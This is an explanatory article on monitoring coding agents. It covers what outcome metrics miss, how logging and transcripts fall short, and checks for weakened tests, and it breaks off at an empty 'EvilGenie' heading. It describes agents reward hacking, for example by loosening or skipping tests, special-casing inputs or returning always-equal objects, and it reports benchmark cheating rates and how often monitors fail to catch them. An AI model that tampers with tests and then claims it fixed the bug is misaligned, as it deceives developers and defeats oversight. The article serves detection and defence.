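# Monitoring what coding agents do, beyond whether they succeed

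## What success metrics for coding agents record and what they leave out

A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase in a loop, reading files, editing them, running commands and reacting to the results. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot agents. Software teams judge these agents mainly by results, counting the tests that pass, the edits that developers accept and the changes that go into the product. Measurements of results alone are called outcome telemetry. The number of passing tests rises by one whether an agent repairs the program or weakens a failing test. Monitoring aims to examine the run as well as its result, by keeping a full record of it, auditing the code changes, and having a model read what the agent did and how it reasoned.

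### One run, from request to change

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the simple loop that Codex runs. A program on the developer's machine sends the model the request, instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again. The loop can run for hundreds of tool calls and ends when the model returns a message to the user without another tool call.

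Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how the agent typically handles the instruction "fix the failing tests". It runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits them, and runs the tests again. It can work on the whole project, including the test files, and can run any command that the developer could run from the terminal. An agent could therefore satisfy the literal instruction without changing the program, for example by editing the tests so that they pass.

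The trajectory is everything that happens in one run, from the request to the final change. The transcript is the stored record of the trajectory and contains messages, tool calls, tool outputs, and reasoning where available.

### The usual counts

A test is a small piece of code that calls part of a program and compares the result with the expected one. The line that makes the comparison is called an assertion. "Tests passed" means that every assertion held when the tests last ran, even if the assertions had been changed before then.

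Acceptance rates date from autocomplete tools, which proposed a line that the developer accepted or didn't. GitHub treats a high rate as a sign that suggestions are relevant and useful. The measure fits agents badly. GitHub's suggestion metrics exclude edits that Copilot's agent mode writes directly into files. Anthropic includes Claude Code's edits in its acceptance rate, but its list of possible sources for the decision shows that, in the data companies can export, an "accept" may come from a configuration setting rather than from a person who looked at the edit.

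A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge into the code or reject. Merged pull requests are probably the most respected of the common counts, because a merge normally means that someone with authority over the code accepted the change. GitHub's product notice *Pull request throughput and time to merge available in Copilot usage metrics* (19 February 2026) introduced a count of merged pull requests created by its coding agent. Anthropic counts every merged pull request that contains at least one line written with Claude Code.

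"Tasks completed" is the loosest measure, since a run can end when the model decides it has finished. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops in an ordinary session when it judges that it has finished or needs more context. Such judgements can often be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 trajectories across 50 tasks and four models. One model submitted work in 100% of its trials, but an external check found that it had solved the task in 44%.

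### Two agents and a rounding bug

Suppose a shop's pricing code has a function, `half_price`, that halves a price and rounds the result to the cent. Half of 5.35 is 2.675, which the shop's rule rounds up to 2.68. The function returns 2.67 because it uses Python's built-in rounding and the computer stores 2.675 as a binary fraction slightly below 2.675. One test checks that `half_price(5.35)` equals 2.68 and fails, while the other 213 tests pass. A developer gives two agents separate copies of the code and asks each to fix the bug.

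One agent finds that the other pricing functions use `round_half_up`, a decimal-arithmetic helper in the same file. It switches `half_price` to that helper, and `half_price(5.35)` now returns 2.68. The other agent changes the test to accept any answer within two cents of 2.68 instead of requiring an exact match. The function still returns 2.67, so the shop keeps undercharging by a cent.

Each agent has changed one line, which version-control software counts as one line added and one deleted. Each tells the developer that it has fixed the rounding bug, and opens a pull request, which a maintainer merges 42 minutes later. The telemetry looks like this:

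| Run | Tests passed | Edits accepted | Lines added / deleted | Pull requests opened | Pull requests merged | Minutes to merge | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that corrected the function | 214 of 214 | 1 of 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 | 1 | 42 | Completed |
| Agent that loosened the assertion | 214 of 214 | 1 of 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 | 1 | 42 | Completed |

The 42 minutes are an assumption, and in practice one reviewer would be quicker than the other. But there is no column for the difference that matters. Real reports are even less detailed. GitHub's, for example, give totals for a user, a repository or an organisation, so each run would add one to the same totals.

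The trajectories differ in plenty of ways:

- The correcting agent edited the pricing file. The loosening agent edited only the test file.
- After the runs, `half_price(5.35)` returns 2.68 in one copy of the code and 2.67 in the other.
- In the loosening agent's run, the tests went from failing to passing with no change to the program between the two test runs.
- The test that exposed the bug would still catch it in one copy. In the other it would let the same bug through again.
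- The correcting agent read the pricing file and found the helper there. The loosening agent need never have opened it.
- "I fixed the rounding bug" is true as the closing message of one run and false as the closing message of the other.
- If the agents' reasoning is readable, one will probably have written about decimal arithmetic and the other about tolerances.

### Reward hacking and test tampering

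The agent that loosened the test was reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of success without doing the task it stands for. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for good results and adjusts to get more of it. Test tampering is reward hacking by deleting, skipping, loosening or replacing the tests that judge the work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which catalogues such behaviour in software tasks, distinguishes test tampering from visible-test overfitting, where the agent writes code that works only for the cases it has seen. An agent would be overfitting if it made `half_price` return 2.68 whenever the price was 5.35 and left the rounding unchanged. It would also get a clean telemetry row without touching a test.

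Both behaviours have been observed. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents programming problems in an environment designed to make cheating easy, and saw explicit reward hacking from both Codex and Claude Code. This shows that commercial agents will cheat, but it is weak evidence of how often they do so in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) includes a case similar to the rounding example. An agent replaced an assertion that a counter equalled 0 with `pass`, the Python statement that does nothing, and added a comment about adjusting the expectation.

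The same publication emphasises the chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it acts or answers. OpenAI found that this text often contained a plan to cheat in plain English, sometimes in the words "Let's hack". When a log includes the chain of thought, it can show what the agent was trying to do, which edits and test results don't. But in the run with the `pass` statement, which came from an experiment that penalised suspicious reasoning, the chain of thought gave no clear warning of the edit that followed.

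### How much a merge tells

The two telemetry rows match only because a maintainer merged both changes. A maintainer who looked at the diff, the line-by-line comparison of the code before and after, would very likely have noticed that one of them altered only an assertion. The usefulness of the merge count therefore depends on how closely maintainers review changes, and studies of open-source projects give little reason to treat a merge as a judgment of quality.

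In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) manually inspected 717 of 9,799 closed pull requests by five agents, all with at least one human comment. Of the 364 that were merged, 288 (79.1%) had no visible round of feedback and no corrections by a reviewer. Reviewers may still have read these carefully and found nothing to correct. In another 56 (15.4%), reviewers had asked for revisions or added commits of their own, so counting these merges as agent successes leaves out the help people gave. Of the 353 rejected pull requests, only 126 (35.7%) reflected a clear failure by the agent. The rest included duplicates, abandoned or superseded changes, and pull requests that maintainers closed without a discernible reason.

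*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes meant to make software run faster. It found that acceptance varied with the agent's track record in the project, the project's earlier merge rate for other agent pull requests, and whether the fix removed or added code. It detected no association between acceptance and the fix's content, description, tests or measurements. These are correlations in a single snapshot of data, and they cover only performance work. If the same pattern holds for bug fixes, a merge count reflects a project's history with an agent more than it reflects the code.

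Merge rates are also hard to compare between agents, because they vary with the type of task. Across 33,596 pull requests, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that maintainers merged about 83% of those from Codex and 43% of those from Copilot. They also merged 84% of documentation changes, but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance work, so an agent that mostly gets easy jobs will look good. Counting merged changes that projects later reverted is an unreliable correction, because projects also revert changes when they redesign or tidy up. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) does not use reverts as a main outcome for this reason.

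### When the outcome is enough

Outcome measures are enough for some work, such as code checked by a strong hidden test suite, meaning tests that the agent can neither see nor edit and that cover the required behaviour thoroughly. The loosening agent's code would fail the original assertion, because the function still returns 2.67, and the special case for 5.35 would fail tests of a dozen other prices. Outcome measures are also enough when a change is small and a competent person reads all of it. In the rounding bug example, that person would see that only one line had changed, in a test file, although the title describes a fix to the pricing.

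Long runs tend to break both conditions. Benchmark makers can hide a test suite because they know the right answer beforehand. A team that asks for a new feature usually has no thorough tests for it yet, and may ask the agent to write them. Jarmak notes that in large organisations the existing tests are often too slow or too partial to run in full on every change, and that reviewers were already scarce before agents gave them more to review. Even where hidden tests exist, they may add less than expected. Gabor and colleagues compared them with a language model acting as judge and with a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests brought only minimal improvement. The tasks were self-contained programming problems, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for a day's work in a large codebase.

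OpenAI calls it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a programmer more skilled than the reviewer. Some of what an agent does also doesn't show up in the tests or the diff. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's file snapshots can't reverse actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. An agent could delete a table of customer records while producing a correct patch, and the patch would still pass a hidden test suite.

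### Evidence beyond the outcome

Three kinds of evidence can fill the gap. The transcript shows the order of events, including commands that left no change in the code, but it is very long for a run with hundreds of tool calls. The diff is much shorter and would be enough to reveal the loosened assertion, but it wouldn't show what happened to the database. The third is a monitor's judgement of the transcript and diff. A monitor is a program or model that reads all or part of a trajectory and judges whether it contains misbehaviour. Monitors can review more transcripts and diffs than any team of people could read, but they also make mistakes.

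Three ratios describe those mistakes. Take 1,000 runs, of which 20 are bad, and a monitor that flags 65 (the figures are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Good runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of good runs that it flags, which is 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad, which is 16 of 65, or about 25%. So a monitor with fairly high recall and a low false-positive rate can still send people about three false alarms for every real case, because bad runs are rare. If 200 of the 1,000 runs were bad and the monitor had the same recall and false-positive rate, it would flag 160 bad runs and 40 good ones, and precision would rise to 80%. Precision is therefore hard to interpret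 without knowing how common misbehaviour was in the runs used to measure it.

All three ratios also depend on someone sorting the runs into good and bad, and people can disagree about that. *The Verification Horizon* classifies a run on Django, a Python web framework, as tampering. In that run, the agent noted an instruction that it didn't have to modify the tests, then created and ran a separate test file. The quoted lines don't show it weakening any existing test. Another reader might well have classified the run as good, and a monitor that flagged it would then have raised a false alarm.

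## Recording the whole run

People can argue over the Django run because they can read lines from it. A monitor can likewise judge only what was recorded. Coding agents record a great deal, but they spread it over several files and machines, and by default the copies they send to a company's own systems leave out most of the text.

### What a complete record holds

Each part of a record settles some question that the other parts leave open. For the rounding bug, the questions might be these:

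| Part of the record | A question that depends on it |
|---|---|
| User and system messages | Did anyone tell the agent that a two-cent tolerance was acceptable? |
| Reasoning | Did the agent know that `half_price` was still wrong when it edited the test? |
| Tool calls with their outputs | Had the agent seen the value 2.67 before it reported the bug as fixed? |
| File edits in order | Did the agent try to repair the function before it turned to the test? |
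| Test runs | Which version of the code and tests does "214 of 214" refer to? |
| Git operations | Which commit holds the change, and on which branch? |
| Network access | Did the agent send the shop's code anywhere? |
| Model version | Was this the model that the company had evaluated? |
| Permissions | Did a person approve the edit, or did a setting allow it? |

Whether an edit is cheating can depend on the messages. If the shop had decided to tolerate a two-cent difference and told the agent so, loosening the assertion would have been ordinary work. The order of edits matters because a diff shows only the net result. If an agent disabled a test while debugging and restored it before finishing, the diff would show neither step.

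A test result is worth little unless the record ties it to a version of the code. Jarmak recommends storing each verdict with the environment and the versions of the code and the checking program, and never carrying a pass over to a later version, however small the change. The record should also have a third status, "indeterminate", for checks that didn't demonstrably run on the right code. Such cases aren't rare. Jarmak cites a study by Ge and Zhang of automated builds in 1,960 open-source Java projects. Developers reran 3.2% of the builds on the same commit, and the outcome changed for 67.73% of those. They presumably reran builds they already distrusted, so the second figure doesn't apply to builds in general.

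A run's record should include the model version for each request, because the version can change during the run. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the guide to exporting data from Claude Code, documents a field that shows whether more than one model served a subagent's requests. A different model can also take over after the first one refuses a request.

Permissions need similar detail. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes an agent that starts with network access off, runs in a sandbox that typically limits it to the current workspace, and follows a policy on when it must ask before acting. If such an agent downloads something, an investigator will want to know who or what allowed it. Claude Code logs the source of each permission decision, but one possible value, "config", covers saved rules, company policy, the permission mode and tools that count as inherently safe. An investigator can't tell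 from the event which applied. Claude Code also logs "config" when the permission request itself fails.

### Where records break

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a run outgrows that limit, the agent program replaces earlier messages with a summary, a step known as compaction. According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, a session that resumes after compaction loads the latest summary, any messages that summary didn't cover, and everything since, but not the messages it replaced. A monitor that gets the agent's current context therefore gets the agent's own account of its earlier work. Claude Code logs the compaction, with approximate sizes before and after, so a monitor can tell that text is missing. Jarmak addresses the same problem in agent memory by keeping an original record that programs may only add to and deriving summaries from it, because a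 summary that has overwritten its source can't be used to restore the lost details.

Subagents, which an agent starts to do part of its job, cause a different gap in the record. In Claude Code, a subagent's tool calls and their results stay inside it, and Anthropic specifies that only its final message returns to the parent. The parent's transcript could then contain "the pricing tests now pass" without showing how that happened. According to Anthropic's guide to subagents, they run in the background by default, can use a different model and set of tools, and can start their own subagents within a depth limit.

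Subagents' transcripts are in separate files. Pearce's *Anatomy of a Claude Code session* shows them in a subfolder beside the main transcript. These files can hold most of the work. The developer lvwerra measured one session in which 22 subagents wrote 200 MB and the parent wrote 101 MB. In lvwerra's two other sessions the parent wrote more, so the share evidently varies a lot.

Records of jobs that run outside the session are harder to recover. An agent may push a commit that starts a build on another machine, or launch a program that keeps running after the conversation ends. The transcript contains the launch command and perhaps a job number, but the consequences are in another system's logs. Claude Code deliberately doesn't pass its telemetry settings to the programs it starts, so a program with its own telemetry won't report to the same place unless someone configures it to. If a background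 command ends because Claude Code stopped, the resumed transcript shows only that the command didn't finish.

Crashes can cut a record off in the middle of an action. In Jarmak's example, an agent asks a ticket service to open a support ticket. The service opens it, but the program running the agent crashes before saving the reply. A transcript rebuilt afterwards may omit the request or show it without an answer. Jarmak proposes recording the request, its effect in the outside system and the saved reply as separate typed events, and generating the readable transcript from them. Jarmak cites no controlled comparison of the two approaches, and the argument is mainly about resuming work safely. For monitoring, the example shows that an unanswered call in a transcript may still have taken effect.

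A company can also miss whole sessions by checking only one source. Claude Code's terminal program, desktop app, web version and VS Code extension each keep a separate list of sessions. The desktop app's coding tab also exports data under a different service name from the terminal program, so a dashboard that filters on the terminal's name will leave out those sessions without warning.

### Joining the pieces

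Shared identifiers let an investigator put the pieces back together. Suppose the agent that loosened the assertion had delegated the edit to a subagent, and the shop later discovers that it has been undercharging. With detailed logging on, the search could go like this:

1. The hash of the agent's commit appears in the logged result of the `git commit` command. That entry also has a session identifier and a prompt identifier.
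2. The prompt identifier picks out everything the agent did in response to the request "fix the bug", including the call that started the subagent.
3. That call has an identifier of its own. According to Pearce, in *Inside the subagent trace file*, a small file beside the subagent's transcript repeats it, so the investigator can open the right transcript and find the edit.
4. The edit has an identifier too, which the permission event shares. The event gives the source of the approval.

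If any of these identifiers is missing, the investigator has to guess from file names and times. Times are unreliable because clocks on different machines can disagree. Claude Code's event counter restarts with each new process, so a later event in a resumed session may have a lower number than an earlier one. Anthropic advises sorting by timestamp and using the counter only to break ties. It also warns that the transcript format is internal and may change with any release, so a company that builds on these links will have to maintain them.

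Logs also don't always show who took an action. Claude Code acts under the developer's account, not a service account of its own, so a database log might attribute a deletion to the developer without showing whether the developer or the agent issued the command. When Claude Code connects with a plain API key or through certain cloud providers, its events don't name the developer unless the company adds the name.

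### What products log

The term "monitoring" is used for collecting usage counters, events or full transcripts. Usage counters are totals, such as the eight that Claude Code exports for sessions, lines changed, pull requests, commits, cost, tokens, edit decisions and active time. GitHub's Copilot reports also consist of totals. Events record each action as a separate entry. A full transcript includes the text from the user, the model and the tools.

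Claude Code continuously saves transcripts to a folder on the developer's machine. Anthropic notes that the same folder holds prompt history, file snapshots and logs. The files stay local unless the developer's company collects them, and Claude Code deletes them after 30 days by default. For agents that companies build with Anthropic's development kit, Anthropic's *Persist sessions to external storage* describes an adapter that copies transcripts to the company's own storage.

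Export to a company's monitoring system is off until someone enables it. Even then, the events contain the length of a prompt but not its words. For each tool call they give the tool's name, the duration, whether it succeeded and the size of its input and output. The two rounding agents would look much alike in such a log, since it has no file paths to show that one of them edited only the test. A company can turn on more:

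| Option in Claude Code | What it adds to the export |
|---|---|
| User prompts | The text of each request |
| Assistant responses | The model's visible replies |
| Tool details | Commands in full, plus file paths and other arguments, cut to 512 characters each |
| Tool content | Tool inputs and outputs, up to 60 KB each by default (requires tracing, which is in beta) |
| Raw API bodies | Whole requests and responses with the conversation history, up to 60 KB each by default, or uncut if written to files |

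Tool details would be enough to show that the agent that loosened the test had touched only the test file. To read the failing test's output, the company would need tool content or raw bodies. The history will soon exceed 60 KB in a run with hundreds of tool calls, so only the untruncated files are safe for runs that long.

Codex has a broadly similar export. *OpenTelemetry events*, a change to Codex's source code by vishnu-oai, describes it as off by default and covering requests to the model, responses, user input, approval decisions and the result of every tool call. The export hides prompt text unless the user enables it. OpenAI (2026) also lists each network connection that Codex's proxy allowed or denied, and enables prompt text in its own deployment. Enterprise and education customers can also get activity logs through OpenAI's compliance platform. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*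 lists logs kept on the developer's machine, including a history file if the user keeps history on. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex ignores telemetry settings in a project's own configuration file. This precaution is worth copying because it prevents a downloaded repository from altering what the company records.

Both products export through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending measurements and logs between programs. Its conventions for generative AI define common names for fields such as the model, operation type and token count. Claude Code uses some of these names. It records a tool call's identifier under both its own field name and `gen_ai.tool.call.id`, and does the same for the requested model and the reason a response ended.

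As Jarmak points out, the shared naming conventions don't require enough information to reconstruct what a run did, and two tools may both record a model call without showing how it changed the work. Agents may also use their own event names, as Claude Code does for permission decisions and compaction, so a company with several kinds of agent will have to translate these names before one monitor can read them all.

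### Who can read the reasoning

The company that develops a model can read its chain of thought, which is how OpenAI found plans to cheat in its experiments. Customers usually can't count on having that access. Claude Code removes the model's extended thinking, Anthropic's name for its reasoning text, from everything it exports, including raw API bodies, and Anthropic states that no setting changes this. For Codex, a sample configuration from OpenAI lets users set the reasoning summary to automatic, concise, detailed or none. A summary may leave out relevant details, and Jarmak cautions that a short generated explanation may not contain the same information as the reasoning traces that researchers have studied.

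A firm that monitors hosted agents will therefore mostly rely on an action-only monitor, which has access to tool calls, outputs and code changes but not the chain of thought. Such a monitor can establish that an agent edited a test and left the function unchanged, but the firm will often have to guess whether the agent knew the function was wrong. The firm could ask its supplier to monitor the reasoning and report suspicious runs, or it could run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep everything the model writes.

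The supplier's record is also incomplete. It includes the tool outputs that go back to the model, but not the reviewer's comments or what the code did a week after release. The two sides could combine their records on a serious case. When tracing is on and Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic, each model request carries an identifier that links the customer's trace to the one on Anthropic's servers. The contract would still need to settle whether the supplier shares reasoning from a disputed run.

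### Separate instruments for outcomes and traces

A good record can help a company find individual runs in which an agent cheated and check, over many runs, whether its success metrics are still valid. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, published in August 2026, Jarmak argues for a separate instrument for each purpose, alongside ordinary checks on the code. Jarmak's "outcome monitoring" tests the outcome telemetry itself. A team chooses a fixed sample of tasks, has experts judge the resulting code without seeing the scores, and measures how closely the scores and judgements agree. It repeats this with each new release. Trace monitoring checks individual trajectories for signs that the agent tried to exploit the evaluation. A person reviews any run with a suspicious trace, which isn't enough by itself to reject the change.

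One reason to record the whole run is that reading the trace and checking the final code miss different problems, which hardly needs an experiment to show. An agent that sincerely believes 2.675 rounds down will leave a trace with no sign of bad intent, but its code will produce a wrong price. Another agent might try to edit a protected test, fail, and then repair the function properly. An expert reviewing its final code would find nothing wrong, because only the trace would record the attempt.

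Jarmak also warns against combining the signals into one score, because any single score can become a target. A 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues supports this. Two reward functions are mutually unhackable if an agent can never raise its expected reward on one while lowering it on the other. Over the set of all stochastic policies, with expected reward linear in the policy, that holds only if at least one of the functions is constant, meaning it rewards every outcome equally. A weighted sum of test results and suspicion scores isn't constant, so it can in principle diverge from real quality, like any other measure. But as Jarmak acknowledges, the theorem doesn't estimate how much searching an agent would need to find such a divergence, and a working agent has far fewer options than "all possible policies". The theorem is therefore a reason to keep a second measure, but it doesn't predict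 when the first will fail.

The most practical reason concerns retries. If a program discards every flagged run and tries again until one isn't flagged, it selects for runs that the monitor can't catch, even though nobody is training the model. Jarmak infers this from training experiments and doesn't measure it for retries. In the previous section's invented figures, 4 of the 935 unflagged runs were bad, so accepting only unflagged runs would cut the share of bad ones from 2% to about 0.4%. But suppose the agent can't do a particular task honestly and every attempt is bad. With a recall of 80%, each attempt has a one-in-five chance of passing unflagged. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Jarmak's rule of sending flagged runs to a person is safer here, because somebody would notice the same task coming back repeatedly.

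Trace monitoring and outcome checks will be harder to keep separate in practice than in theory. Without the chain of thought, much of what a trace monitor examines is the same edits that a check of the diff would cover. Both also depend on the same records, so a lost subagent transcript or a broken link between a run and its commit can cause errors in both. Outcome checks are also largely untested. Jarmak's evaluation framework checks whether merged changes survive for 30 days, and blocks publication of results if survival stops tracking the scores. It has run only on replayed data, so there is no evidence yet that the check works.

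## Checking the diff for weakened tests

Version control stores the diff of every change, so a team can check diffs even if it has never exported a transcript. The rounding example is easy to judge, but most diffs are harder because honest developers often edit tests too. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. About 60% changed test code, whether or not an agent had taken part. An alert for every edited test would therefore flag most changes, and people would soon ignore it.

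### What to look for

| Change | Example in the shop's code | Legitimate change that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or skipped test | The agent marks the 5.35 test as skipped | The shop drops the test of a discount it no longer offers |
| Loosened assertion | Any answer within two cents of 2.68 passes | A calculation gives slightly different decimals on different machines |
| Replaced expected value | The test now expects 2.67 | The shop decides to round half-cents down |
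| Hard-coded output | `half_price` looks up answers in a list copied from the tests | The program contains a table of tax rates fixed by law |
| Special case for a visible input | `if price == 5.35: return 2.68` | The shop never charges less than one cent |
| Edit to the test runner or its configuration | The runner no longer collects the pricing tests | The team moves slow tests to a nightly run |

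Agents that use hard-coding or special-casing leave the tests unchanged and put the trick in the program, which the company then ships. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes two stranger tricks of this kind. In one, an agent built an object that compares equal to any text a test might expect. In the other, a function counted its calls and returned a different answer on the second call.

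### One diff, six checks

Suppose the shop has a second failing test, for a price of 1.15, which should halve to 0.58 and comes out as 0.57. Asked to fix the rounding bug, an agent submits this:

```diff
--- a/tests/test_pricing.py
+++ b/tests/test_pricing.py
 def test_half_price():
-    assert half_price(5.35) == 2.68
+    assert half_price(5.35) == pytest.approx(2.68, abs=0.02)

+@pytest.mark.skip(reason="flaky")
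 def test_half_price_small_amount():
     assert half_price(1.15) == 0.58
```

The next test run reports 214 passed, 1 skipped and no failures. The function is as wrong as before.

The easiest check is a list of files that the agent may not change. A team can refuse any diff that touches them, or restore the originals before running the tests. Either would stop both edits here, as well as an edit to the runner's configuration if that file is on the list. But agents often have to write tests. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, they edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the task asked for new tests. A team could let agents add tests and require a person's approval to change existing ones. That rule should interrupt agents less than people. Milanese and colleagues compared pull requests of the same size within the same project and found that those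 with agent involvement added tests more often and modified or deleted them less often.

Comparing syntax trees takes little more effort. A syntax tree represents each function, marker and comparison in a program as a separate node, so a script can count tests and assertions before and after a change. Here it would find two tests and two assertions both times, plus one new skip marker. It would catch the skip but miss the loosened tolerance, unless it also compared the assertions and checked whether an exact number had become a range. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* used a cruder rule that looks for removed assertion lines and added skip markers. That rule would catch both edits, since the diff shows the original assertion as a removed line, but it would also flag every legitimate correction of an expected value.

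Counting assertions also requires a script that recognises them. The classifier in *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) missed 11.58% of the assertions in agent-written tests, compared with 1.46% in human-written ones. The assertions it missed included bare `assert` statements, which the shop's tests use.

A stronger check runs the test files from before the agent's run against the agent's program. Both original tests fail on this diff, and nobody has to interpret the edits. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* also looked for cases where the agent's version passed its own tests but failed the original ones. It found none, and no added skip markers. False alarms come from intended changes in behaviour. If the shop had decided to round half-cents down, the original test would fail on correct code. Updating tests after such changes is a normal part of maintenance, and *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026)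 scores agents on identifying which tests to modify, delete or add after a change. The original tests also can't reveal a special case for 5.35, because that is the price they check and the program gets it right.

Hidden tests use other prices, so they can catch the special case as well as both edits in the diff. Someone has to write them and know the right answers, and the choice of prices matters. For example, the faulty function correctly halves 1.01 to 0.51, because the computer stores 1.01 slightly above its true value. The broken code would therefore pass a hidden suite that tested only that price.

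The original and hidden tests fail only if the program is wrong. If an agent fixes the function but leaves the tolerance at two cents, both will pass, and the suite will be worse at catching the next bug. Mutation testing is designed to find such weaknesses. It plants small bugs in the program and runs the tests against each one. If the tests still pass, they have a gap. With the widened tolerance, they would miss a planted error of one cent. The method takes a lot of computation because it repeats the tests for every planted bug, and it doesn't distinguish deliberately weakened tests from those that are weak by accident. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test writing, replaced the whole body of a mail-handling function with `return 0`. A weak test written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still passed because it covered a case in which the correct result was 0.

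In the last check, a model reads the request and the diff and judges whether the edits to the tests follow from the request. "Fix the rounding bug" doesn't imply a two-cent tolerance, and nothing in the diff supports the claim that the second test is flaky. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, includes a checklist for this kind of review. The reviewer extracts the numbers and strings from the diff and looks for the same values in the tests. A shared 0 or empty string is usually harmless, but an exact expected output isn't. The reviewer also looks for code that detects whether it is running under a test, which the checklist rates as critical.

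| Change | Protected files | Syntax trees | Original tests | Hidden tests | Mutation testing | Model review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted or skipped test | Yes | Yes | If the code is wrong | If the code is wrong | If no other test covers the code | Usually |
| Loosened assertion | Yes | Sometimes | If the code is wrong | If the code is wrong | Yes | Usually |
| Replaced expected value | Yes | Rarely | Yes | If the code is wrong | No | If the request settles the right value |
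| Hard-coded output or special case | No | No | No | Usually | No | Usually |
| Edit to the runner | If listed | No | With the old runner | With a separate runner | Often | Usually |

"Usually" in the last column is generous for large codebases, as the experiments below suggest.

### ImpossibleBench: tasks with no honest pass

Measuring how often agents cheat in ordinary work is hard because someone has to decide for each run whether an edit was justified. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by building tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, and SWE-bench, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects, so that the tests contradict the task description. The "one-off" version makes one expected value wrong, and the "conflicting" version adds an assertion that contradicts an existing one. For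 SWE-bench, the researchers discarded altered tests that either the official fix or an empty patch could pass, which left 349 tasks in each version. The LiveCodeBench set, which wasn't filtered this way, has 103 in each version.

Agents could read and edit the tests. The main prompt told them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description, so any pass counts as cheating. After a failed submission, agents received the test results and could try again, up to ten times.

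The study tested eight models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini; Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7; and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a mixture of methods.

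These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest one. The strict prompt helped much less on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, but letting the agent hand the task to a person cut GPT-5's rate there from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The reduction was much smaller for Opus 4.1. Teams can easily add this option, and it only slightly lowered performance on the ordinary tasks.

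A high score on ImpossibleBench doesn't mean that an agent cheats as often in its ordinary work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes models that fabricate when there is no solution from models that take shortcuts when an honest solution exists, and ImpossibleBench measures only the first. Researchers also disagree about what counts as cheating. Gabor and colleagues point out that many of the recorded "hacks" corrected a wrong test, which is arguably what a user would want even though the instructions forbade it. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, add that agents may repair inconsistent tests and disclose the repair. An agent that does this against instructions has disobeyed but hasn't deceived anyone, and a pass rate doesn't show whether the agent disclosed the change.

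Zhong and colleagues also used the cheating runs to test Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as monitors. The models flagged 86–89% of the runs from LiveCodeBench. They flagged a much smaller share on SWE-bench, where tasks involve several files in a real project, the kind of work companies would want to monitor. Sonnet 4 flagged 42–50% of those runs and Opus 4 flagged 57–65%. In some of the missed runs, the monitor accepted a plausible but mistaken justification from the agent.

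### Newer models and wrong tests

In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) corrupted SWE-bench tests in the same style and reported a headline cheating rate of 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model. GPT-5's rate varied so much with the prompt that 76% and 81% are too close to show a trend, but they suggest that the problem hasn't gone away.

They mainly asked whether a model can spot the contradiction before any agent starts work. Someone reviewing a diff also needs to know whether a test's old expected value was right, because replacing a wrong value is a correction rather than tampering. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol the code and the tests and took the majority of five votes. The model judged 39.8% of the corrupted tasks consistent and never answered "inconclusive", though that was an option.

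Their alternative has one agent write a formal specification from the task description without seeing the tests, while another translates the tests. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then checks a proof that no implementation could satisfy both. The proof is reliable only if both translations are accurate, and 52 of the 60 that the researchers audited were faithful to the task.

| Result with GPT-5.6 Sol | Majority of five votes | SpecGuard |
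|---|---|---|
| Corrupted tasks wrongly passed as consistent | 39.8% | 8.1% |
| Corrupted tasks left undecided | 0% | 34.9% |
| Sound tasks wrongly flagged | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| Average cost per task | $0.84 | $0.26 |

SpecGuard's main advantage is that it reports when it can't reach a verdict. On 22 wrong tests from real GitHub projects, it found a conflict in nine, cleared one and left twelve undecided, so a person would still have to settle more than half of them.

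### EvilGenie: three detectors compared

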